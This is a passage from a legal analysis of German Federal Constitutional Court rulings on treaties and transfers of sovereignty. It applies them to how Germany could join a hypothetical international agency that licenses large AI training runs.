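A complainant can also ask for a preliminary injunction to stop ratification in the meantime. The court grants these reluctantly, especially where foreign policy is involved. But an injunction is usually unnecessary because the President waits anyway, as he promised to do on 13 January 2021. He also held back promulgation in 2023, when a small satirical party challenged an EU reform of European Parliament elections, and the court then unanimously dismissed the challenge as inadmissible (Knecht 2025, *Breaking with Lisbon*). A complaint can therefore delay a treaty for months even if it has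 little merit.

The 2021 order limits what such complaints can achieve. Voters can't use the right to democratic self-determination to have a treaty checked against the whole constitution. They must show in detail how the treaty affects the protected core of democracy. According to the court, it would be enough to show, for example, that a treaty:

- lets the new body decide the extent of its own powers;
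- gives it a blanket authorisation without the necessary safeguards;
- considerably curtails the Bundestag's powers, particularly over the budget;
- subjects citizens to a political authority that they cannot escape and cannot influence on free and equal terms; or
- fails to provide the minimum of democratic legitimation and oversight.

The new complaints did none of this. One argued that the patent judges lacked independence because they serve renewable six-year terms and have no adequate way to challenge their dismissal. The court replied that this concerned the rule of law, and that the complainant had not explained what it had to do with democracy. Complainants also could not rely on a conflict between the agreement and EU law, because such a conflict would not make a German statute invalid.

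The software company, which specialised in AI programming, relied instead on its right to effective legal protection. To do so, a complainant must show that the treaty already directly affects its own legal position. The company could only say that it might one day be in a dispute before the patent court, and the judges dismissed this as too vague.

The President signed the act in August 2021, and the Unified Patent Court opened on 1 June 2023. Four years and five months passed between the first Bundestag vote and promulgation. The wait for the first decision took almost three of those years, the new legislation about ten months, and the second round of complaints most of the rest. The time after August 2021 went mainly into preparing the new court, so the missing votes explain only part of the delay until 2023. Even with a two-thirds vote, Stjerna could still have sued over the other objections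 he raised in 2017. But the Constitutional Court found those inadmissible, so the first case might have ended much sooner.

### Which majority the example agency would need

Under the reasoning of the 2020 decision, the example agency would most likely fall under Article 24(1), which would let the Bundestag approve it by a simple majority. This is because countries outside the EU could join the agency, it would apply its own treaty rather than EU law, and it would not replace a procedure already in the EU's treaties. The Commission might campaign for the agency, but that support is unlikely to change the classification without other ties to the EU.

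The Bundesrat might still have to consent. The patent agreement required its consent for two reasons unrelated to Article 23. The agreement made the member states liable for the court's breaches of law, and it exempted the judges' salaries from taxes that partly go to the Länder. An AI treaty that made Germany liable for inspectors' mistakes, or exempted the agency's staff from German income tax, would probably need 35 votes in the Bundesrat for the same reasons.

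A link to EU AI law could change which majority is needed. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the agency's licensing threshold. Many companies would therefore answer to both the agency and the Commission. Overlapping subject matter alone seems too weak a link to make Article 23(1) apply. The case for applying it would be stronger if EU law accepted the agency's licence as proof of compliance with the AI Act, or if the treaty required the agency to use the act's definitions. It would be strongest if EU states set up the agency among themselves because they could not agree to give the Commission the same powers, since that would largely repeat the history of the patent court.

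Even then, the court would require a two-thirds majority only if it found that the treaty changed the Basic Law in substance. Issuing licences is administrative work, so the argument about Article 92 does not apply directly. A challenger could point to the Eurocontrol decision, in which the court described transfers of sovereign powers in general as amounting in substance to constitutional amendments. The challenge would be much easier if the treaty created a tribunal with exclusive jurisdiction over licensing disputes, because the tribunal would displace German courts. Drafters may well want one, since a company that is refused a licence needs somewhere to appeal. A treaty that created such a tribunal and had close ties to the EU would probably need 420 votes.

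Neither patent court order settles whether a voter could bring this kind of complaint against a body with no EU connection. A challenger would argue that the agency has one. If the government can win 420 votes, it should do so in a recorded vote, whichever article it relies on. Otherwise, it would have to keep the agency clearly separate from the AI Act, both in the treaty and in the explanatory notes to the approval act, because the judges looked at the patent agreement's origins and purpose as well as its text.

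## Defining the agency's mandate precisely enough

Even a unanimous Bundestag cannot approve a treaty that leaves the new body's powers open. It must be able to foresee which powers it is transferring, and it must keep a say over later extensions. The Federal Constitutional Court developed this requirement most fully in its judgment of 12 October 1993 on the Maastricht Treaty, which founded the EU.

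### The complaint against Maastricht

The Bundestag had approved the treaty in December 1992 by 543 of the 568 votes cast, and the Bundesrat unanimously. Manfred Brunner, a former European Commission official, and four German members of the European Parliament lodged constitutional complaints. The Federal President delayed ratification until the court had decided.

Brunner argued that the treaty made his vote meaningless. According to the complaint, European law already determined nearly 80% of the rules in economic law and had prompted almost half of all German statutes. The treaty would move more decisions to the Council, where national governments make European law and can outvote Germany. His most serious objection was to Article F(3), under which the Union "provides itself" with the means to attain its objectives. He read this as allowing the Union to extend its own powers at will, an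 authority German lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*.

The Federal Constitutional Court's judgment, *BVerfGE 89, 155*, dismissed most of these claims as inadmissible. It found that the Basic Law gives individuals no right to the referendum that the four parliamentarians had demanded. The judges examined only Brunner's claim under Article 38. They held that the article guarantees voters more than the right to vote and have their votes counted fairly. It also gives them a right to help legitimise public authority and influence how it is used. A transfer of powers can violate that right if it takes so much from the Bundestag that the core of democracy protected by Article 79(3) is lost. Later challengers, including those who contested the patent court agreement, also relied on Article 38.

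Brunner lost on the merits, and Germany ratified the treaty on the day of the judgment. In a cabinet handout reproduced in GHDI's *Constitutional Reservations against Maastricht Dismissed* (1993), the government welcomed the ruling as "a pleasing confirmation" of its policies. But the court had upheld the treaty only on a narrow reading, and it warned what would happen if European institutions interpreted it more broadly.

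### Legitimacy through national parliaments

The judges accepted that a state loses some control whenever it joins a body that can bind its members. They held that not every lost vote breaches democracy, because requiring unanimity for every decision would put each state's will above the community's and prevent democratic states from integrating. In their view, the approval act provides a democratic basis in advance for both the organisation's existence and its power to decide by majority. Majorities must still respect the constitutional principles and elementary interests of the member states.

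After ratification, legitimacy comes mainly through the national parliaments. Voters elect a parliament, which controls a government, which sends a minister to the Council. The European Parliament also adds legitimacy, and can add more as European nations grow closer. As long as national parliaments provide most of the legitimacy, they must keep substantial tasks.

Critics attacked the idea of a people behind this reasoning. The judges had written that each people needs fields of politics in which to express what binds it together, "relatively homogeneously", in spirit, society and politics. Joseph Weiler, a scholar of European law, objected that this tied democracy to nationhood and so ruled out a European democracy almost by definition. But the judgment's conditions for democracy include open debate, visible decision-making and authorities that citizens can address in their own language,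 and the judges expected that these could develop across Europe. Dieter Grimm, then a judge in the court's other senate, argued similarly that the problem was Europe's lack of shared media and public debate, not a lack of common ancestry.

A more practical objection is that the chain is weak, because the Bundestag can influence only one minister among many. The court answers that parliament consented to majority voting in advance, but this is persuasive only if parliament knew what the majority could decide. The precision of the treaty text is therefore very important, and it would matter even more for the example agency, which has no elected parliament of its own and would depend entirely on the national chain.

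### What parliament must be able to foresee

The Federal Constitutional Court held that an act approving a treaty violates Article 38 if it does not define the transferred rights and the intended integration programme clearly enough. A vague act would let the organisation claim powers that nobody had named, and so would amount to a blanket authorisation. It is enough that parliament can foresee Germany's rights and duties, especially where the organisation will act directly within the German legal order. The court accepted less precision than in an ordinary statute because a government has to negotiate a treaty's wording with other states.

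The Maastricht Treaty passed this test because the judges read Article F(3) as a statement of political intent. They read it this way partly because it lacked the details that the European treaties give when they grant a power, namely the institution that holds it, the procedure and usually the majority required. The German government also assured the court that the other member states shared its reading, and a senior Commission lawyer confirmed at the hearing that the Commission did too.

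A treaty's goals cannot fill such gaps. The court allowed institutions to interpret a specific power in light of the treaty's goals, but the goals alone cannot create or enlarge a power. The treaty must also define the means. An AI treaty that let its agency "take all measures necessary to prevent catastrophic risk" would therefore be vulnerable to constitutional challenge, however urgent the goal.

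The judges distinguished uncertainty about powers from uncertainty about events. Nobody could know in 1993 whether the euro would be stable or which countries would join. The judges held that this did not make the treaty too vague, because each further step towards the euro depended either on conditions that parliament could already foresee or on a new decision by the German government, which parliament could influence.

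The court applied this to the convergence criteria, the economic tests that a country had to meet before adopting the euro, such as limits on inflation and budget deficits. A protocol to the treaty defined these in figures, and only a unanimous Council could settle further details or depart from the protocol's definitions. The Council decided by majority whether a country had met the criteria, but the court held that this vote could resolve only differences of assessment. Germany's partners therefore could not loosen the criteria without its consent. An AI agency's compute threshold raises much the same problem.

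The German court warned that if European institutions developed the treaty beyond what the approval act covered, their acts would not bind in Germany, and German authorities would have to refuse to apply them. It reserved the right to check whether the institutions had stayed within those limits. Critics feared that European law would stop being uniform if every national court did this. The German court has since limited its review to clear and serious breaches.

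### NATO's new tasks

Many treaties change in practice while their text stays the same. The NATO treaty of 1949 is built around collective defence, but at a summit in Washington in April 1999, NATO's members adopted a Strategic Concept that provided for military operations in response to crises, even when nobody had attacked a member. In Germany, the parliamentary group of the PDS, a left-wing party, argued that the government should have asked the Bundestag for a new approval act.

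The Federal Constitutional Court (2001) rejected the application, although it called crisis operations an important expansion that the treaty had not implied. The Concept had no ratification clause, and most of its text described the political situation or stated general intentions. It did not oblige members to take part in crisis operations, which they would decide on case by case and by consensus. The judges therefore concluded that the Concept developed the treaty rather than amended it, so the government did not need a new approval act. They thought a stricter rule would create legal uncertainty and hamper the government in foreign policy.

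The judges acknowledged the danger that governments could gradually change a treaty's content. The Bundestag could respond by questioning ministers, using its budget powers or passing a resolution, and no German soldier could take part in an operation without its approval. It could also go to court if the government helped to develop NATO beyond the approval act. But the judges would intervene only if a development infringed "essential structural decisions" of the treaty system, or if the alliance abandoned its purpose of keeping the peace. A later application over the deployment in Afghanistan also claimed that NATO had developed beyond the approval act, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2007) rejected it as unfounded.

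In *Die NATO und das Verfassungsrecht*, Sauer (2002) considered the 2001 ruling a missed chance to strengthen parliament, and thought the court had avoided political trouble by keeping its earlier position. The criticism has force because a parliament that can only question ministers after a summit has less influence than one that votes beforehand. In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) on the Lisbon Treaty, the court itself demanded more of parliament in EU matters, at least where institutions can change treaty law without ratification.

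The NATO ruling would only partly help the example agency. Its council could probably issue guidance on how to declare a training run, or reorganise its inspectorate, without a new German statute. But the court was lenient towards a military alliance that acts by consensus and lets each member stay out of a crisis operation, whereas the agency's council can outvote Germany and its decisions bind companies.

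### The committee in the Canada trade agreement

The court was more demanding about a treaty body with express power to change the rules. The Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) between the EU and Canada creates a Joint Committee of EU and Canadian representatives, whose decisions bind both sides. The committee can amend the agreement's protocols and annexes, which make up most of its text, and can add categories of intellectual property to those the agreement protects.

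More than 193,000 people joined constitutional complaints, and the Left Party's parliamentary group brought its own case. In October 2016 they asked the court to stop the German government from agreeing to provisional application, which means applying parts of a treaty before every member state has ratified it.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) saw two weaknesses in the committee. First, its decisions were subject to "any necessary internal requirements", but the clause on annexes provided only that the parties "may" approve a change, so approval was possibly optional. Second, Germany had no seat of its own. The committee acted by mutual consent, so the EU could block a decision, but the Council could normally set the EU's position by qualified majority, against Germany's vote. The judges thought democratic legitimacy was likely to be assured only if Germany had to approve decisions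 affecting member states' powers or the scope of the integration programme.

They still refused the injunction, mainly because blocking the agreement could have done lasting damage to the EU's standing as a negotiating partner. In return, they expected safeguards during provisional application:

- The government would agree to apply only those parts that undoubtedly fell within the EU's powers. This excluded investment protection and its tribunals, portfolio investment, maritime transport, recognition of professional qualifications and labour protection.
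- Committee decisions would need a democratic safeguard. The judges suggested that the Council adopt the EU's position on annex changes unanimously, which would give Germany a veto.
- Germany would formally notify the other parties that it could end provisional application on its own if these measures failed.

The governments responded with a set of declarations. In one, the Council and the member states restated that they would adopt a position by common accord whenever a committee decision fell within the member states' powers. The judges had suggested unanimity for all annex changes, but in December 2016 they accepted this narrower commitment on the understanding that all the member states' concerns would be taken into account. Germany and Austria declared that they could end provisional application.

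CETA has applied provisionally since September 2017. When the court decided the main case on 9 February 2022, fifteen EU states had ratified the agreement and Germany had not (Federal Constitutional Court, 2022). The court rejected the challenge to provisional application as unfounded, according to its press release, *Constitutional complaints and Organstreit application directed against the provisional application* (2022). The consumer group foodwatch, which had helped to organise one of the complaints, still claimed a partial victory. Its *German Federal Constitutional Court ruling on CETA* (2022) argued that the committee could no longer decide without the German government and the Bundestag. Foodwatch was on the losing side, and its view goes further than the 2016 conditions, which required German influence but not a Bundestag vote on each decision.

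### Technical changes by ordinance

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can keep up with technology without repeated parliamentary votes. Its members can change the annexes by a simplified procedure if the change is purely administrative or technical. If the organisation's Executive Council recommends the change and no member objects within 90 days, it is approved. If a member objects, the conference of all members decides. Members can use this procedure to change the lists of controlled chemicals, but not the rules on challenge inspections.

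Because of this procedure, the German approval bill of 1994 let ministers adopt such changes by ordinance. The Bundestag could not give them unlimited discretion, because Article 80 of the Basic Law requires a statute to specify the content, purpose and scope of any power to issue ordinances. Even a technical change can have serious effects. In November 2019, for example, the members added the Novichok nerve agents to the most strictly controlled list, after attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018.

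The example agency could not simply copy this model, because its licensing power brings it under Article 24(1), which rules out consent by ordinance. An ordinance could implement changes that the approval act already covers, but it could not add to the agency's powers.

### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

Suppose Germany has approved the example agency with a licensing threshold of 10^26 operations. The council then lowers the threshold to 10^25 by a two-thirds vote, with Germany voting against. A developer in Munich now needs a licence for a planned run of 3 × 10^25 operations that required none before the vote.

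The council has a good argument that this is a technical update. The type of licence is the same, and the treaty expressly lets the council change the number. Algorithms also improve, so the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. At the threefold yearly reduction that Scher and colleagues cite, it falls tenfold in about two years and one month. If the council votes that long after the Bundestag approved the old threshold, the new one covers models about as capable as those the old one covered at the time of approval.

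That argument is much stronger if the treaty specifies the threshold's purpose. The treaty could require a licence for models above a described level of ability, use the compute threshold as a proxy for that ability, and set 10^25 as the lowest figure the council may choose. Parliament could then foresee the reduction. Like the vote on whether a country met the convergence criteria, the council's vote would be a majority judgment within limits fixed by the treaty. If the council made the same cut after six months, the cited rate of improvement would justify lowering the threshold only to about 6 × 10^25. The rest of the cut would look like a decision to regulate more companies, though a court would probably allow the council some margin for error.

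The example treaty currently gives neither a purpose nor a minimum for the threshold. The council could lower it to 10^23 FLOP, which OpenAI's GPT-3 had already exceeded in 2020, and so bring a large part of the industry under its control. Supporters could point out that the treaty, unlike Article F(3), names the institution, procedure and majority required for a change, but parliament still would not know how far the threshold could move. Lowering it would also fail the test applied to the euro, because the change would depend neither on conditions that parliament could foresee nor on Germany's consent.

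Germany's Constitutional Court might declare such an approval act void, but it would more likely uphold the act on a narrow reading, as it did with Maastricht. It could interpret the clause as allowing only changes that keep pace with technical progress. The treaty would survive, but the council could not be sure that a deeper cut would apply in Germany. The 2016 CETA ruling also suggests a narrow reading, because the judges wanted German approval for decisions that affect the scope of the programme. Germany has a vote on the agency's council, which it lacked on CETA's Joint Committee, but it can still be outvoted.

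Some changes would create a new power wherever the computing threshold was set. For example, if the council began to count the computing used to run a finished model as well as to train it, the agency would be licensing the use of AI. The Bundestag had considered only the licensing of training, so a new approval act would be necessary.

### Review of bodies outside the EU

Ultra vires review is best known from disputes about the EU, but it originated partly outside the EU. In the Maastricht judgment, the court cited its Eurocontrol decision as authority for requiring a foreseeable programme and for checking whether an organisation has exceeded it. In 2001 it used the term "ultra vires" for developing NATO beyond the approval act. These cases give good reason to think the court could also review an AI agency's decisions.

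It is less clear who could ask the court to do so. In the NATO cases, the court reviewed the German government's part in the alliance's decisions, in proceedings that protect the rights of the Bundestag. The Maastricht judgment allowed individual voters to bring a claim, but described that claim only for transfers under Article 23. A developer affected by a lower threshold would probably be better placed to bring a case than an ordinary voter, since the Eurocontrol case reached the court through companies that had to pay the charges in dispute. In 1993 the court also departed from part of its Eurocontrol decision by holding that its task of protecting fundamental rights extends to the acts of supranational organisations.

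No court is known to have found that a body outside the EU exceeded its powers in this way, so it is also uncertain how strict the review would be. The lenient NATO test seems unsuited to an agency that can bind companies against Germany's vote, and a court would more likely start from the test it uses for the EU. If the court found that the new threshold went beyond the approval act, German authorities could not enforce the threshold against the developer in Munich, although Germany might still have a duty to the other members under international law to comply with it.

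## Keeping core state functions under national control

A treaty can define an agency's powers precisely and still transfer too much. For example, the Bundestag could not approve a treaty that let the agency decide when German soldiers go to war, however clearly the treaty defined that power. In its judgment of 30 June 2009 on the Treaty of Lisbon, the last major revision of the EU's founding treaties, the Federal Constitutional Court explained what must stay under German control.

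### A treaty upheld and a statute rejected

The Lisbon Treaty kept much of a proposed European constitution that had failed a few years earlier. It extended the EU's powers in criminal justice and trade, and it let governments change some treaty rules without new ratification. The Left Party's parliamentary group and several individuals challenged the German act approving the treaty, partly because they thought the treaty left the Bundestag too little to decide.

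The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the approval act and a related amendment to the Basic Law. It found a third law unconstitutional because that law gave the Bundestag and the Bundesrat too small a role in EU decisions. Germany could not complete ratification until parliament had corrected this. All eight judges agreed on the result and seven on the reasons. Niedobitek (2009), in *The Lisbon Case of 30 June 2009*, pointed out that one could equally call the approval act unconstitutional until parliament met the court's conditions. Parliament passed a new statute and Germany ratified the treaty in September 2009.

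### The core that no majority can give away

Article 79(3) protects the principles in Articles 1 and 20 of the Basic Law from amendment. The court listed these as democracy, the rule of law, the social state (the state's duty to ensure a fair social order), republican government and federalism, together with as much of each essential basic right as human dignity requires. It explained the clause as a response to the historical experience of free constitutions eroding slowly or breaking down suddenly.

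Courts often weigh constitutional interests against each other, but Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that nobody may weigh the principle of democracy against other interests, because Article 79(3) of the Basic Law makes it inviolable. On that reasoning, a government defending a treaty would have to show that German elections still decided enough, and could not make up for a failure to show this by arguing that the treaty prevented a disaster.

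The court also concluded that no German institution may make the country part of a European federal state, because that would irrevocably transfer sovereignty to a new holder. Only the German people could take that step, by a direct decision. The court left open whether the principles in Article 79(3) would bind them in making that decision.

The Federal Constitutional Court enforces these limits through identity review, which allows it to declare an EU act inapplicable in Germany if the act violates the protected core. The court reserved this power to itself so that lower courts would not each decide which European rules to apply, and described it as an exception under strict conditions. It compared the power with the *Kadi* ruling of 2008, in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to let a UN Security Council resolution override the EU's fundamental principles. The comparison suggests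 that a treaty body's global membership and urgent purpose would not protect it from review.

### Powers that an organisation gives itself

In the Maastricht case the court had already ruled that an organisation may not decide the extent of its own powers. In 2009 it applied that ban to several procedures that came close to allowing it:

- The flexibility clause lets the Council act without a specific power if this is necessary to achieve one of the EU's objectives.
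- The general bridging clause lets heads of government move a field of policy from unanimous to majority voting. Any national parliament can object within six months.
- A clause on criminal law lets the Council add new kinds of crime to those on which the EU may legislate.

Each procedure requires unanimity, so the German government could already block it. The court still required a German statute before the government agrees to any of these steps, because it feared that ministers might not realise how much influence they were giving up for future cases. A right to object was not enough, and parliament's silence could not count as consent. The judges called parliament's duty to approve such steps the responsibility for integration. This duty continues after parliament approves a treaty and covers how the treaty develops.

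The Lisbon Treaty has an "emergency brake", which a government can use to suspend an EU proposal that would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system. In this part of the judgment, the court allowed the German government to use the brake only on parliament's instructions. Halberstam and Möllers (2009), in *The German Constitutional Court says "Ja zu Deutschland!"*, point out that this rule may weaken the national control it was meant to protect, because if parliament is deadlocked, the government cannot act and the proposal goes ahead.

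Requiring the Bundestag's consent before Germany's representative votes would achieve little in the example agency, because the other members can outvote Germany on the licensing threshold. For changes that go beyond what the Bundestag approved, the drafters would need to require unanimity or let members opt out. They should also keep the council from changing its own voting rule, since that power would raise the same objection as the bridging clause and, unlike that clause, would give Germany no veto.

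### The areas that the court called sensitive

Even a precise and limited transfer can take away decisions in which citizens most need a say. The court named five groups of decisions it considered especially important for a democracy's ability to govern itself.

| Area | Why the court considered it sensitive | What may be transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law and procedure | Punishment expresses a community's moral condemnation and intrudes deeply on liberty. Views about what deserves it depend on culture and language. | Rules on specific cross-border matters that leave states substantial room |
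| Police and military force | Deploying troops endangers soldiers and others, and can entangle the country in serious conflict. | Joint command centres and coordinated arms procurement, but not the decision to deploy |
| Taxing and spending | Parliament must answer to voters for the total burden on them. | Obligations that leave the Bundestag overall responsibility for the budget |
| Social policy | The Basic Law requires a fair social order but leaves the means to political choice. | Coordination and gradual approximation, but not the fundamental decisions |
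| Culture, including schools, family law, language and religion | These decisions rest on beliefs and traditions that differ between countries. | What cross-border coordination requires |

The court left room for some transfers in these areas. It said that democracy does not oblige Germany to keep any predetermined number or type of powers, and in its press release, *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), it emphasized interpreting such powers narrowly. Steinbach, in *Lisbon Judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court*, read the list more strictly, as core functions that Germany cannot transfer or can transfer only under restrictive conditions.

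The judges interpreted the EU's powers over criminal law narrowly, for example. The Lisbon Treaty allowed the EU to set minimum rules on crimes and penalties in any field where it had already harmonised national laws. The judges thought this power was potentially limitless and would be unconstitutional if read literally. They upheld it on the condition that the EU first clearly establish that enforcement has failed and that only criminal penalties could fix the problem.

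The judges allowed no flexibility on two points, however. First, the Bundestag cannot give up its say over armed deployments abroad, so Germany may not agree to a treaty change that would let other states commit its troops by majority vote. Second, no authority may punish a person who is not culpable. The court treated this rule as part of Germany's constitutional identity. It derived the rule from human dignity, because punishment presupposes someone who could choose between right and wrong.

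### The dispute over the list

No article of the Basic Law contains this list. Halberstam and Möllers wrote that German scholars had long hoped for a theory of the tasks a state must perform, but that nobody had managed to write one. They thought this was because an open democratic process makes it hard to define the necessary tasks in advance. They added that the US Supreme Court had struggled to define the traditional areas of state regulation and abandoned the attempt.

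*An association of sovereign states*, a commentary on the judgment, noted that the list leaves out monetary policy, traditionally a primary concern of states, and avoids any conflict with the powers that the EU already held. The list therefore looks more like an inventory of what Germany still controlled in 2009 than a theory of what a state needs. The commentary also objected that much of the judgment depends on sovereignty, which the Basic Law never mentions. Tomuschat (2009) saw the list as a line of defence for German sovereignty and found the whole ruling sceptical of European integration.

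In *Defending Sovereign Statehood against Transforming the European Union into a State*, Grimm (2009) called the objection about the missing word "rather strange". Courts often rely on concepts that a legal text does not name, as the EU's Court of Justice did when it ruled in 1964 that European law takes precedence over national law. But Grimm found the reasoning behind the list somewhat unclear, because the court neither barred the EU from these areas nor said what would follow if the EU became heavily involved in them. He read the list as a "warning sign" and thought the judges could have decided the case without it.

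Grimm nevertheless thought they had reason to give a warning. Many EU powers are defined by a goal, such as a common market, rather than by a subject. Almost any national law, including one on divorce or education, can obstruct such a goal, so a state can lose authority through interpretation without amending a treaty. Grimm mainly doubted the ban on joining a European federal state. If that state were as democratic as Article 79(3) requires, membership might re-establish the protected principles at a higher level instead of abolishing them. He agreed that the people would have to consent directly, but thought an ordinary constitutional amendment could provide for the referendum.

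The critics are probably right that the judges could not have derived these five areas from the text alone. But the practical effect has been modest, because the court did not strike down any power in the Lisbon Treaty for falling within them.

### Identity review since 2009

The court's identity review has rarely changed the outcome of a case. In December 2015 the court overturned a German court's decision to extradite a man whom an Italian court had sentenced in his absence to thirty years in prison. The German court had not adequately examined whether he would get a new hearing of the evidence, and without one, Italy might have punished him without properly establishing his guilt. The judges concluded that EU law did not require the extradition either, so they did not have to set EU law aside. In 2022 they found that the EU's borrowing for pandemic recovery did not violate constitutional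 identity.

The most revealing recent case is about elections to the European Parliament. In 2011 and 2014, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down German thresholds for these elections, which denied seats to parties whose share of the vote was too small. The Court's *Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 26 February 2014* (2014) describe a 3% threshold as a serious interference with equal suffrage that conditions at the time could not justify. An EU reform of 2018 then required large member states to set a threshold of at least 2%. The satirical party Die Partei challenged this reform in 2023.

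The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the challenge as inadmissible on 6 February 2024, which finally allowed Germany to approve the reform (Kohn 2024, *On the Threshold to a new electoral law*). Because the threshold now came from EU law, the judges asked only whether the EU had manifestly exceeded its powers or touched the core of democracy, and no longer whether the German legislature had a compelling reason for it. They gave the European legislature broad discretion and found that Die Partei had not shown that a violation of that core was possible. Identity review is therefore much weaker than ordinary constitutional review, and a rule that would fail as a German statute may survive as an international obligation.

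Knecht interprets the 2024 decision as a break with Lisbon. In 2009 the court had denied that the European Parliament represents a European people and had placed national parliaments at the centre of EU democracy. In 2024 it accepted without comment the EU treaties' description of the Parliament as representing the EU's citizens, and called it influential. The court had originally developed the idea of a responsibility for integration to limit integration, but now derived from it a German duty to help keep the Parliament able to function.

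Knecht acknowledges that the tests for identity and ultra vires review have not changed, and that the judges may simply have wanted to dispose of an uncontroversial complaint. The court's silence about a European people is weak evidence of a new theory of democracy. The new duty is better evidence, because the court stated it expressly. The friendlier approach may not last, since two of the judges whom Knecht considers open to integration were replaced in October 2025.

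The court would probably not show an AI agency the same goodwill. Its new tone is based on the EU having a directly elected parliament and on Germany's constitutional commitment to developing the EU. The example agency has no parliament, and Article 24(1) allows Germany to join such bodies but does not commit it to developing any particular one. The agency's drafters should plan for the court's stricter 2009 reasoning.

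### Licences, military sites and criminal penalties

Licensing civilian computing falls outside the five areas. It is economic regulation, and it addresses a danger that crosses borders, which is the kind of reason the court accepts for a transfer. The Bundestag would still decide how schools, hospitals and public offices use AI. The assessment would change if the agency's licences came with conditions about content. A rule on what a model may tell users about politics or religion would affect freedom of expression, which the court also counted among the essential areas of democratic life.

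Inspections of military data centres are more sensitive, but the inspectors would not decide whether German troops go into action. Germany's armed forces already escort chemical weapons inspectors at military sites, and a similar arrangement for data centres would probably be acceptable.

Licensing is the more difficult power because the example treaty does not exempt military training runs. The agency could refuse a licence for a system that the Bundestag had funded for the armed forces. States have long accepted limits on their weapons, so this power alone might not violate the constitution. A court would be more concerned if a refusal could in practice prevent a deployment that the Bundestag had approved. An exemption for the armed forces would avoid the problem but leave a large gap in the treaty.

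The example treaty contains no criminal penalties, though its drafters might want them if fines would not deter a company that expects to earn billions from a model. The safest design would require each state to make unlicensed training a crime but let its parliament define the offence and set the sentence. The drafters would also need evidence that fines and other administrative measures were not enough, because the court required this for the EU's criminal law powers.

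If the German offence applied to any run above the council's current threshold, a vote abroad could turn a lawful project into a crime. In 2009 the court required a German statute whenever the EU extended its list of crimes, and it would probably require one here too. The Bundestag could write a fixed number into the criminal statute and decide separately whether to follow each change the council makes. The offence would also have to require fault, so that an engineer who reasonably expected a run to stay below the limit would not be punished for a miscalculation.

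An agency that put people on trial and imprisoned them itself would have little chance of approval. The judges acknowledged the development of international criminal justice for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, but the case for extending it to training a model without a licence is much less obvious.

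## Giving binding decisions to independent experts

Whether a large training run is safe enough to go ahead is a technical question, so drafters may want experts rather than diplomats to answer it. Suppose the example agency's council keeps the power to set the licensing threshold, but a board of experts decides each application and takes no instructions from any government.

German constitutional law treats a board of independent experts as a problem even if the treaty defines its task precisely. When a German ministry issues a licence, a chain of accountability runs from the decision through government and parliament to voters, because a minister can overrule the officials and must answer to the Bundestag for them. Nobody who answers to a parliament can overrule an independent board. Germany would also share the choice of an international board's members with many other countries.

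The Federal Constitutional Court accepted one such body in 1993, when it allowed the European Central Bank (ECB) to run monetary policy independently. Article 88 of the Basic Law expressly provides for the ECB's independence. The Basic Law has no similar provision for other international experts, so the court had to decide how far such independence could extend beyond the ECB.

### Bank supervisors who take no instructions

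The question arose after the financial crisis, when the EU put the ECB in charge of supervising the eurozone's most important banks and created a Single Resolution Board to wind up large banks that fail. The ECB took over supervision of 118 banks, 21 of them German, while about 1,400 German lenders stayed with the national regulator BaFin, according to Matussek (2019), in *German Judges Reopen Old Wounds Over Scope of ECB Powers*. The complainants argued that the ECB could start supervising any smaller bank whenever it liked, and that the Bundestag should never have agreed to this.

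The court rejected their complaints on 30 July 2019, but only after reading the rules narrowly. The EU treaties let governments give the ECB "specific tasks" in banking supervision. The Federal Constitutional Court (2019) examined the German word for "specific" and concluded that a substantial part of supervision had to stay with the member states. The EU's Court of Justice had taken a broader view that May, holding that the ECB had exclusive competence for the tasks in question and that national authorities only helped to carry them out at smaller banks. The German judges did not think this ruling required them to change their reading.

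The court's press release, *If interpreted strictly, the framework for the European Banking Union* (2019), describes the reduced democratic legitimation resulting from the ECB's independence as a cause for concern, because the ECB already had a far-reaching monetary mandate that was hard to contain. The new rules also stopped German ministers from giving BaFin instructions about its tasks under the scheme. The judges thought this clearly created tension with the principle that all public authority comes from the people.

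The court accepted independent supervisors for two reasons. First, the specific task justified their independence, which made supervision more effective and protected it from political pressure and from the banks. Second, other safeguards partly made up for the lost control. Elected governments helped appoint the supervisors' leaders. EU law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights, limited what the supervisors could do, and banks could challenge their decisions in court. The supervisors also had to report to the EU's institutions and to national parliaments. For the Resolution Board, the court added that the EU and its members must remain able to amend or revoke the rules that gave the Board its powers.

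None of these safeguards lets a parliament change a decision about a particular bank. The Bundestag can find out what the supervisors did, complain about it, and press for new rules. The court described the arrangement as acceptable "ultimately" or "in the end", which suggests the arrangement was close to the limit. It also expected the Bundestag to make full use of the opportunities it had.

The court held that German institutions must keep watching how international organisations use the powers transferred to them, which would include an agency outside the EU. The duty is stricter when the body has only weak democratic legitimation, as would clearly be the case for an expert board that licensed AI training.

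### The test for exceeding a mandate

Such supervision is of little use without a remedy for when the experts exceed their mandate. Ultra vires review, which the court developed in its earlier Eurocontrol and Maastricht cases, is meant to provide one. The court set out the modern test on 6 July 2010 in a dispute about a worker who helped make brake pads.

The case, *Honeywell*, concerned a German car parts supplier that in 2003 had hired previously unemployed people on fixed-term contracts, some of them aged 52 or over. German law allowed such contracts without any special reason for workers of that age, because the government hoped that employers would then hire more of them. One of the workers sued for a permanent job. While the case was going on, the EU's Court of Justice held in another case, *Mangold*, that the German rule discriminated on grounds of age. It relied partly on a directive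 that Germany still had a year to implement, and partly on a general principle of European law that only two of the fifteen member states had written into their constitutions. Germany's Federal Labour Court followed *Mangold* and ruled against the company, which then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the European judges had invented a rule they had no power to make.

According to the *Headnotes to the order of the Second Senate of 6 July 2010* (2010), the Constitutional Court will find an EU act ultra vires only under strict conditions:

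- The EU body must have manifestly exceeded its powers.
- The act must shift the balance of powers significantly to the member states' disadvantage.
- The Court of Justice must first have had the chance to interpret the treaties and rule on the act.

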